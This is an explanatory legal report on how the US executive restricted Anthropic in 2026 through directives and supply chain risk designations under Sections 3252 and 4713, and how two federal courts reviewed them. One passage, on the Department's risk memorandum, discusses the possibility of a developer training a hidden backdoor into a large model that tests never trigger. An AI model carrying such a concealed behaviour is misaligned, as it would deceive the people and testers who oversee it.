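# How the US government restricts AI companies without a court order, and the legal limits on doing so

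## How the US executive can restrict a company without going to court

The US executive branch (the President, the departments and the agencies) can restrict a company's business without first obtaining a court order. Such a restriction is called an administrative measure. An official can bar a supplier from government contracts, tell a firm that it needs a licence before it exports a product, stop buying from a company, or ask it to change course, with or without a threat. In 2026 the government took several administrative measures against Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude AI models. The lawsuits that followed depended on fairly old law about what officials may do and who has to go to court when they act.

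### Where the power comes from

Neither the President nor any other official has a general power to tell private companies what to do. The authority must come from the Constitution or a law passed by Congress, and this applies to executive orders too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, such orders mostly direct other officials and affect private people only indirectly. Without legal authority, a presidential proclamation aimed at private people can only urge them to act. For example, a president who tells agencies to stop using a product is directing his own staff, but he would need a law to order private banks to stop using it.

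The leading case is *Youngstown* (1952). During the Korean War the steelworkers' union announced a strike, and President Truman, fearing for the war effort, ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take control of the nation's steel mills. According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him order the workers back for eighty days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and he did not use it. The Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to seize the mills.

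Lawyers now cite the case mainly for a separate opinion by one justice. Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject, a grouping that he himself called somewhat over-simplified:

- Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The President then has the most power he can have, his own plus whatever Congress can delegate, and anyone who attacks the act carries a heavy burden.
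- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President can rely only on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome tends to depend on events more than on theory.
- Congress has shown, expressly or by implication, that it does not want this done. The President has only his own powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject, and courts should examine the claim with caution.

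Jackson thought that Truman had acted against the will of Congress, because Congress had already provided other ways to get steel, such as seizing a plant that failed to fill compulsory orders or taking over facilities through eminent domain. A president who bypasses such methods cannot claim that Congress has set no policy on the matter.

The government also argued that Truman could seize the mills as Commander in Chief, since troops in Korea needed the steel. Jackson would have given a president wide latitude to command the armed forces against the outside world, but none to turn that power inward on a lawful dispute between industry and labour. He wrote that the military title does not make the president "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

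This scheme helps lawyers see where to look, but it settles fewer cases than its fame suggests. The government can usually name a statute, and the parties then argue about what that statute permits. Even when the government names none, the challenger may lose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (the Presidential Directive), and the company argued that nothing in the Constitution or any statute allowed it. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She found that Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the President clearly exceeded his background constitutional authority. An allegation that a president has overstepped a statute is not by itself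 a constitutional claim. She still ruled against most of the agencies, on free speech and due process grounds.

### Statute, court order, agency decision, request

Restrictions on a company can take four basic forms, which differ in who decides, what evidence the decision is based on, and who must act first if the company objects.

Congress enacts a statute when both houses pass a bill and the President signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. Nobody has to prove a case before a law passes, so members may act on hearings, press reports or a hunch. A company that thinks the law is unconstitutional has to either challenge it in court or wait for the government to enforce it and then raise the objection as a defence.

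To get a court order, the government must first sue the company. The company answers, and a judge decides on evidence that both sides have had a chance to challenge. A party that wants a permanent injunction, a lasting order to do something or stop doing it, ordinarily has to show that it has suffered an injury that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would not harm the public interest. In an emergency a judge can act within hours, but the government still has to ask, and the company can carry on as before until the judge rules.

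When an agency makes a formal decision, one of its own officials decides, based on a file that its own staff put together. Most such decisions come out of informal proceedings, in which the agency may rely on any evidence it had at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). Congress can require certain steps. For example, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), a procurement law that the government used against Anthropic, requires a written finding by the head of the agency and, except in urgent cases, advance notice to the supplier. But no one outside the agency has to approve the decision, and a company that objects has to go to court.

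An informal request has no legal force, and an official can make one without evidence or a finding. If the company refuses, the official must find a formal power to use or drop the matter. Courts often cannot review these requests. The Congressional Research Service lists cases in which judges declined to review agencies' negotiating positions and press releases because these did not legally count as "agency action". A company that complies because it fears the official will use a formal power may therefore never get a court hearing, unless it can show that the pressure itself violated the Constitution.

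### What happens when the company sues

An administrative measure can take effect as soon as an official signs it. The company then loses a contract or holds back a shipment, and the restriction stands if the company does nothing. To overturn it, the company has to show that the agency was wrong, whereas a government suing for a court order would have to prove its case before the restriction took effect.

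Companies usually challenge executive restrictions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets courts set aside agency action that is unlawful or arbitrary. They can challenge only final agency action, which means that the agency has finished deciding and that its decision settles rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The President is not an "agency" under the Act, so a company that objects to his order generally sues the officials who carry it out.

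A court may treat even a social media post as a reviewable agency order. About an hour after the Presidential Directive, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Department of Defense now uses the name Department of War), posted on X that no military contractor could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately. Government lawyers urged the court not to take the post, known as the Hegseth Directive, literally, because the Secretary had no authority to issue so broad an order. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still treated it as final agency action. She reasoned that if lack of authority put an order beyond review, there would be little point in reviewing orders for lack of authority.

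Once a challenge passes that threshold, the court decides whether the statute allowed the action and whether the agency followed the required procedure. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, it also decides whether the agency considered the right factors and gave reasons that fit its evidence. Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, and the challenger carries the burden of persuasion. But the court judges the decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend it with reasons they thought of later.

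An APA suit normally starts in a federal district court but rarely goes to trial. The judge usually decides by summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Some statutes instead require a petition for review, which asks a court of appeals to examine the agency's decision directly. One of these statutes covers actions under Section 4713. A supplier has 60 days from notice to file the petition and can file it only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as that court explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

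Court review takes months, so what happens in the meantime can matter as much as the final ruling. A preliminary injunction forbids a party to do something until the court decides the case. A stay suspends an agency's decision while a court reviews it. Anthropic filed in the California court and the D.C. Circuit on 9 March 2026 and asked both for interim protection. The California court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on 8 April.

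A restriction stays in force unless a court suspends it, and the refusal shows that judges may decline to do so even when they take the company's complaint seriously. A court deciding on a stay considers the challenger's chance of success, the irreparable harm it would suffer without one, the harm a stay would do to the other side, and the public interest. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and called its questions "novel and difficult", but did not rule on the merits. They refused the stay because they considered a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" less serious than having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The same court ruled for the government on 25 September, 200 days after the petition, and the exclusion had stayed in force throughout.

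A company that wins its case may not recover its lost sales. The APA allows suits against the federal government but not for money damages, and the D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's losses as irreparable because it saw no way for the company to recover them. The Tucker Act allows claims for breach of contract, which helps with a cancelled agreement but probably much less with customers who leave because of a label.

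There are serious reasons to let officials act before a court reviews the measure. They may know things that a judge does not, and a real saboteur could do harm before a hearing. But a mistaken or vindictive measure can also do harm before a hearing, and officials can easily claim urgency. In his concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Robert Jackson suspected that the framers of the Constitution thought emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

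### The government as buyer and as regulator

The law also treats the government differently as a customer than as a regulator. As a customer, it can choose its suppliers much as a private firm can. The Supreme Court recognised that freedom in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), and nobody in the California case disputed that the Department of War could pick another AI vendor. To regulate people who may have no contract with it, the government needs a grant of legal power, and constitutional rights apply in full.

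In free speech cases, it matters whether the government is acting as a customer or as a regulator. If an agency drops a contractor over something the contractor said, courts normally weigh the speech against the government's interest in running its own operations well. Lawyers call this *Pickering* balancing, after a 1968 case about a public employee. When the government acts as a regulator, its interest in efficiency carries much less weight.

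The government is clearly acting as a customer when it chooses a rival's product for its next contract, and it would clearly be regulating if it forbade a private bank to use Claude. Other restrictions fall in between. The government might shut a vendor out of all its contracts, which ordinarily requires debarment, a procedure with notice and a chance to respond. It might tell its other suppliers not to use the vendor's product on government work, which still looks like a customer specifying what goes into the goods it buys. Or it might tell those suppliers not to deal with the vendor at all, even on work unrelated to the government, which is hard to see as a customer's decision.

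The Hegseth Directive, on its face, went that far. Lin held that the February and March measures together were an exercise of sovereign power. They permanently barred Anthropic from every agency, reached private dealings well outside the government's supply chain, and made a public example of the company. Government lawyers had described the agencies' part as "internal IT housekeeping". The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure, which covered the Department's own contracts and subcontractors' work on them. It concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Department considered essential, which is the kind of reason a buyer has for rejecting a supplier.

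A central question is whether the government ever needs to do more than stop buying a company's product. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the Washington judges that a government unhappy with the model could decline to buy it without a declaration that damages the company's reputation. The government answered, as it had in California, that Claude could still reach military systems through other contractors. That concern is reasonable in general, but it did not persuade Lin, because the memo justifying the designation never mentioned it and ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of excluded firms as subcontractors.

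Because the Department of War is such a large customer, it can also restrict a company through its choice of contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the department could have enforced the Hegseth Directive without a fine or a lawsuit, by quietly declining to sign new contracts with firms that kept working with Anthropic.

By the summer of 2026 the government had used most of these forms of action against Anthropic. The Presidential Directive and the Hegseth Directive both came on 27 February. In early March the Department of War formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, Section 4713 and 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252). In June the Commerce Department sent a letter adding a licence requirement for certain exports.

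## Supply chain risk designations and the two laws behind them

The Department of War used two laws against Anthropic, Section 3252 and Section 4713. Each lets senior officials take a "covered procurement action", which in practice means keeping a supplier out of certain contracts or subcontracts, but they must first put certain findings in writing. Lawyers and officials call that written determination a "designation", although the word doesn't appear in either law.

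Whether a company can get into court may depend on whether it is challenging the label or the exclusion. Under Section 4713, a supplier can seek review only of a "covered procurement action." The D.C. Circuit was not sure that Anthropic was challenging one when it refused a stay in April, in an order partly reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Secretary's notice had taken every such action at once, against all of its products and with immediate effect. The court went on to decide the case.

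### Section 3252: adversaries and national security systems

The older law dates from a time when the military worried about where its computers and software came from. A 2010 Senate report warned that suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code into critical systems, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Congress responded with Section 806 of the 2011 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, and that provision later became Section 3252.

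The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* now contains the definition. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine a covered system, at any stage from design to maintenance, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system. Congress did not define "adversary". The Department's 2012 instructions for implementing the law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The last phrase could include a hostile American, but the list suggests that the Department had spies and attackers in mind, not vendors who argue about contract terms.

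A covered system is a national security system. Under *Requirements for Information Relating to Supply Chain Risk*, a subpart of the Department's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the term includes systems for intelligence, cryptology, command of military forces and weapons, other systems critical to military or intelligence missions, and systems that hold classified information. It ordinarily excludes software for routine business such as payroll, finance or logistics. The law also applies to information technology that the Department buys to put into a covered system, if tampering with that item could endanger the system.

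Congress gave this power to the Secretary of Defense and the Secretaries of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. They can reject a bidder that fails qualification standards on supply chain risk, or one that doesn't get an acceptable rating on it when officials compare bids. They can also tell a contractor not to use a particular subcontractor. For example, the Army could tell the builder of a missile control system not to buy circuit boards from a certain firm. In each case, the purchase must already include supply chain risk among its requirements or its criteria for judging bids.

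Before using the power, a Secretary has to complete several steps, some of which come from the statute and some from DFARS:

1. Consult procurement officials or other relevant officials in the department.
2. Obtain a joint recommendation from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Chief Information Officer that a covered system faces a significant supply chain risk. They must base it on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence.
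3. Find in writing that using the power is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk.
4. Find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
5. Notify the relevant committees of Congress, with a summary of the risk assessment and a discussion of the less intrusive measures that officials considered and why those would not do.

The statute itself once required the joint recommendation and the intelligence assessment. Congress removed both requirements in December 2024, along with a requirement that the acquisition under secretary agree to the written findings and a limit on how far down a Secretary could delegate the decision. DFARS still contains all four. An agency generally has to follow its own rules until it changes them. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California counted the lack of an assessment from the intelligence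 under secretary among the Department's errors.

The Department could weaken this safeguard, however, by amending its rules, which it can do without Congress. The statute would still require the Secretary to consult relevant officials and send the committees a summary of the risk assessment, but anyone could write the assessment.

The finding about less intrusive measures is probably the hardest to make honestly, since ordinary purchasing rules offer many alternatives. Anthropic lists several in its brief: an agency can end a contract for its own convenience, order work to stop, negotiate a subcontractor's removal, or decline to award the next contract. A Secretary who uses Section 3252 has to explain to Congress why such measures would not be enough.

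Section 3252 does not entitle the supplier to notice or a chance to respond. Lin supposed that Congress left out the usual protections for contractors because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors without due process rights. But she held that an American company still has a constitutional right to notice, even if the statute doesn't provide one.

A Secretary may withhold the reasons for an exclusion after finding in writing that disclosing them would be a greater risk to national security than withholding them. In that case, Congress has barred review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office", Congress's auditing agency, "or in any Federal court". A bid protest is the usual challenge by a firm that has lost a contract. The wording could bar only bid protests or all lawsuits. Section 3252 has no review procedure of its own, so if the Secretary does not withhold the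 reasons, a company can sue in a district court under the APA, as Anthropic did.

### Section 4713: any person and almost any technology

Congress passed Section 4713 in December 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Anthropic, the Senate report on the bill gave two recent examples of supply chain risks. One was Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, whose products Congress had already banned from federal agencies. The other was Huawei and ZTE, Chinese telecommunications firms whose equipment, according to the report, the Chinese government had used for "nefarious purposes".

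Despite that background, the law is not limited to foreign threats. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* covers the danger that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data", or otherwise "manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works or the information on it. The section never uses the word "adversary". Anthropic's brief attributes the danger to "adversaries" and "hostile actors", but the company drew that idea from the law's history and the verbs that follow "any person".

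Those verbs leave it less clear what the person must intend. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" imply ill will, but someone can extract data or manipulate a product for other reasons. The D.C. Circuit's majority decided in September 2026, with one judge dissenting, that the definition does not require a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sets out both readings. The majority's reading may not be final. Anthropic petitioned again on 13 October, and Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to rehear the case.

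The head of any executive agency, including the Department of Defense and NASA, can use Section 4713. The law covers information technology, cloud computing, telecommunications equipment and services, and any other product or service that contains information technology. It also covers the processing of certain sensitive but unclassified government information, even on a private company's computers. Section 4713 would therefore cover an ordinary office chatbot, while Section 3252 would cover one only if it were part of a national security system.

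An agency head has the same options that a Secretary has under Section 3252, and can also find that the supplier is not a "responsible source", which makes it ineligible for the contract. As under Section 3252, the purchase must involve a requirement or criterion about supply chain risk, but this condition now excludes few purchases. The National Law Review reports that an October 2023 interim rule put supply chain security clauses into all federal solicitations and contracts issued after 4 December 2023.

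Ordinarily, the supplier can respond before the agency decides. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer first review any risk assessment that the government's designated agency has made available, and jointly recommend action. The agency then notifies the supplier and explains the basis for the recommendation, as far as national security and law enforcement allow. The supplier has 30 days to submit information and arguments. The agency must keep the notice confidential until it decides, so a supplier that persuades it not to act may never be publicly labeled a risk.

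After the 30 days, the agency head considers any response, consults the chief information security officer and makes the written determination. It must contain the same two findings as under Section 3252, that the action is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It must also state whether it applies to one purchase or a class of purchases. The agency then notifies many congressional committees and leaders.

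There is an exception for emergencies. If the agency head determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the supplier first and hear from it afterwards. Congress did not define the phrase, and the D.C. Circuit's April order treated its meaning as unsettled. The exception has limits, though:

- The agency may depart from the normal order only as far as the urgent interest requires.
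- It may delay the notices to the supplier and to Congress, but the text does not excuse it from the joint recommendation or from either written finding.
- It must take the procurement action within 60 days of the determination, and tell Congress within seven days of acting.
- As soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, it must give the supplier the full notice, promptly consider any reply, and change the determination if the reply warrants it.

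A hearing after the exclusion protects a supplier less than one before it. By then the supplier has lost business and reputation, and officials who have told Congress and the public that it is dangerous have some reason not to change their minds.

Section 4713 has some controls that Section 3252 lacks. Each agency head must review every determination once a year, adjust the exclusion as appropriate, and report to Congress in any year when the agency uses the power. Agency heads may delegate the power no further than one level below the deputy secretary. An agency may not exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it has foreign owners. The power expires on 31 December 2033, but it is unclear from the text what then happens to exclusions already in force.

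### The two laws side by side

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense (now War) and the Secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Who can be the threat | "An adversary", which the law does not define | "Any person" |
| Motive required | Hostile: the California court looked for a reason to suspect covert sabotage | None, according to the D.C. Circuit's majority; the dissenting judge would require hostile intent |
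| Systems reached | National security systems and the information technology that goes into them | Nearly all information technology and telecommunications that an agency buys, and products that contain them |
| Notice to the supplier | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond before the decision; in urgent cases, afterwards |
| Court review | District court, under the APA; no bid protest if the Secretary withholds the reasons | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |
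| Duration | No time limit and no scheduled review | No time limit on an exclusion, but a yearly review; the power expires at the end of 2033 |

An agency that can choose between the two laws would have good reason to prefer Section 4713, because it covers far more products and, as currently read, does not require the agency to show that anyone intends harm. The agency does have to give the supplier a hearing, but an exception for urgent cases lets it delay that hearing. The Department of War used both laws against Anthropic, so it had a second legal basis when the California court blocked the first.

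### What the laws do not authorise

Both laws allow only decisions about a bidder, contractor or subcontractor, which officials must make in the course of an agency's purchase. Neither law lets an official fine a supplier, order it to redesign a product or force it to keep selling to the government. One department also can't use them to exclude a company from another department's contracts, and under Section 4713 each agency head acts only for that agency.

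The two statutes also give officials no control over a contractor's private business. If an aircraft manufacturer uses Claude to plan its sales to commercial airlines, the Department cannot use either statute to stop it. The Hegseth Directive purported to prohibit such use, and government lawyers conceded that the directive had no statutory basis.

The limits are less clear when a contractor uses the excluded product as a tool for government work. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an account from the law firm Wiley, reports that the government's lawyers read Section 3252 narrowly. They told the California court that the designation did not apply where Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor, so a contractor with an ordinary Claude licence could use the model even to write software for a national security system. They added that the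 Department might still forbid that use, but only under some other authority.

Section 4713 goes further because it takes effect through a standard contract clause. According to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), a filing by four technology trade groups, the clause applies to anything a contractor uses in performing the contract. The government told the D.C. Circuit much the same thing, saying that contractors may not use Anthropic's products while working on Department contracts. A programmer who wrote military software with Claude could therefore comply with the Section 3252 designation and still breach the Section 4713 one. A large contractor with both civilian and military work may find it simplest to drop the product altogether, though neither law requires this.

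### Exclusion orders and earlier use

The 2018 Act also created a broader measure, the exclusion or removal order. An exclusion order stops agencies from buying a supplier's products, and a removal order makes them remove installed products. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, investigates supply chain risks and recommends orders. Only the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can issue them, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). These officials must weigh factors that Congress listed, such as the product's security and reliability, and give the supplier 30 days' notice and a chance to respond.

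Each official's order covers only the systems under that official's authority. A company would be excluded from the whole government only if all three issued orders, or if other agencies adopted an order that one of them had issued. Such an order is still formally much broader than an action under Section 4713, which covers one purchase or a class of purchases, though the class can be very large. The Secretary of War applied his determination to all of the Department's covered procurements, so its effect on Anthropic was close to that of an exclusion order, without the Council's involvement. Anthropic also warned that, because the Department has a seat on the Council, the designation could start the process towards a government-wide order.

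Before 2026 the government had announced only one such order, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in September 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss-based cybersecurity company, and its affiliates. The order excluded them from contracts with the intelligence agencies. It also required their products to be removed from those agencies' systems and from systems for sensitive compartmented information, a category of especially restricted intelligence. The order had taken effect on 11 July and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

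The order also barred contractors from supplying Acronis products under new or modified contracts with the agencies it covered, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Contractors have to check the government's website for new orders at least every three months.

Anthropic presents the Acronis order as the model case for the 2018 Act and points to the Russian government's praise of Acronis. That praise may well be why officials acted, but the published order includes no explanation, so it is weak evidence of what the government thought the Act was for.

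Section 4713 had even less of a history. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that, to its knowledge, no agency had ever publicly used it. Anthropic is an interested party, but the court also described the questions as novel, and a writer at Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, called the Act "rarely used". Agencies may have used it secretly, since an agency head can classify the determination.

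Earlier uses of Section 3252 are even harder to count because the law does not require the Department to publish its exclusions. A Secretary who withholds the reasons for an exclusion may tell affected parties only what they need to know to carry it out.

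## The designation of Anthropic and how two courts read the two laws

The dispute behind the two designations began as a contract negotiation. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. Officials seemed to trust Anthropic. According to the Northern District of California, the Department's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

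### Two limits on the use of Claude

Customers accept a usage policy that lists what they may not do with Claude. The Department's version was looser than the public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit gave the example that Claude could identify a military target, determine that it met the criteria for an attack and launch the strike on its own. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Department asked Claude to do.

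In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every limit and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so letting Anthropic keep its two limits would have been an exception to a general policy.

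Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI makes surveillance possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law did not reassure him. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The Department maintained that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that a vendor should have no veto.

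Both sides had a reasonable point. A commander needs to know in advance which tools will work and can't plan around a supplier's opinion of each mission. But Congress has passed few laws about the technology, so requiring only that its use be "lawful" is a weak limit.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, press reports traced the Department's demand to questions Anthropic asked about the military's use of Claude in connection with the January 2026 operation against Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to the court record, however, the Department made the demand some months before the operation. The questions may still have hardened the Department's position, and Michael later held similar questions against the company.

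### The ultimatum, the directives and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not describe the models as unsafe or insecure. But he told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners and from other agencies. Alternatively, he said, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

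These threats are not strictly inconsistent, although one treats Claude as too dangerous to keep using and the other treats it as something the Department can't give up. An unreliable supplier is more dangerous when the customer can't do without it. Judge Lin nevertheless took the second threat as evidence that the Department did not really fear sabotage.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

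President Trump posted the Presidential Directive at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY," gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase out its products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then issued the Hegseth Directive, writing that his decision was "final." He told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, forbade military contractors to deal with the company, and told Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

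Michael completed a risk memorandum afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations under both laws on 3 March. Anthropic received letters about them on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the Section 4713 determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued. The exclusions took effect immediately and had no end date.

The Department's Chief Information Officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Department systems and networks within 180 days, and told officials to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defense firms. Lin dates this order to 5 March, while the D.C. Circuit dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

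On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. He wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Anthropic also asked the Department to reconsider, but the Department refused in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). By then, two petitions from Anthropic had reached the D.C. Circuit or would soon reach it, and the court joined them on 24 June.

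### The effect on customers and contractors

The Department cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to an account of the D.C. Circuit case. Law firms alerted clients to how far the measures might reach, and some suggested that defense contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner, whose Anthropic contract was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military.

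Trade associations told the California court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Some of their members had already built Anthropic-assisted work into products they sold to the government, and had no clear guidance on what to do about it.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue in 2026 by several billion dollars. A company suing the government has an incentive to estimate high, but the government offered no competing figure and instead cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because they came after she had blocked the measures in March.

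That only partly answers the government, because Lin's injunction did not cover the Section 4713 exclusion, which remained in force while the company grew. The exclusion may still have cost Anthropic money, but the growth suggests that the wider threat to its private business was more damaging.

### What Michael claimed

Michael's four-page memorandum was the only risk analysis behind the Section 3252 designation. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit, too, took the Department's reasons largely from it. Michael argued that the usage limits gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. He also described several dangers and explained how he thought a manageable contract dispute had become a threat to national security.

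| Michael's claim | What the California court had before it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during an operation | Sworn statements from Anthropic that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it. The government offered no contrary evidence |
| Claude could "drift" and get worse as Anthropic adds data | Sworn statements that an installed model does not change. Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it, and the Department decides whether to install that |
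| A new model could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Department and cloud companies test each model before use. Nobody explained why those tests would miss a problem |
| Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations | Michael later cited a meeting in December 2025, where the company said that the Department would have to call it in real time for an exception to a limit |
| Anthropic's leaders questioned a use of Claude during an operation | An unnamed executive made a comment to a software vendor. Amodei told the Department before the directives that Anthropic had no objection |
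| Anthropic grew hostile in the press during the negotiations | Amodei had published an essay and given an interview. Hegseth had also criticised restricted AI models in public |

The most serious of these claims is that the model could contain a hidden backdoor. Engineers can't read a large AI model line by line as they can ordinary software, and tests only show how it behaves on the prompts that someone tries. A malicious developer might therefore train in a behaviour that testers never trigger. But any developer could do this, and government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael needed a reason specific to Anthropic, and the only ones left were its contract terms and its conduct.

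His complaint about real-time approval has some merit, because an officer who has to telephone a vendor during an operation has a practical problem even if the vendor always agrees. The obvious remedy is to buy from another vendor, which Amodei had offered to make easier. A company's wish for such calls does not imply that it would secretly corrupt its product.

### The California ruling on Section 3252

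Judge Lin decided the California case on 27 August 2026 in a 59-page order. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including free speech and due process, and held that the Hegseth Directive and the Section 3252 designation violated the APA in several independent ways.

The ban on contractors' private dealings was the easiest part to reject, because the government had conceded that no statute authorized it. But Hegseth had never withdrawn the post. When Lin asked in March whether the government would agree to an injunction against that part of the directive, its lawyer refused and told her that the Department "will take action as needed". Any firm that dealt with both the Department and Anthropic in the meantime was breaking the order as written.

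#### The meaning of "adversary"

Section 3252 does not define "adversary", and Lin did not fully define it either. She read the word together with the verbs that follow it, such as "sabotage" and "subvert", and concluded that Congress was concerned with "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". When a vendor openly refuses a clause, the customer knows about the refusal and can go elsewhere, whereas a saboteur hides what it is doing.

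Government lawyers replied that Anthropic's public criticism of the Department and its questions about a use of Claude were evidence that it might turn to sabotage if it failed to get its way. Lin found nothing connecting that conduct to sabotage. She reasoned that months of cordial negotiation do not ordinarily end in sabotage, and that many IT vendors could put a harmful function into an update if they wanted to. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If that made a supplier a potential adversary, she reasoned, the Secretary could apply the label to any company he found arrogant or difficult, and the statute would no longer restrict him.

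She accepted that courts owe the Department deference when it predicts threats. But she thought that even under the greatest deference, the Department needed some "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage, and that it had none.

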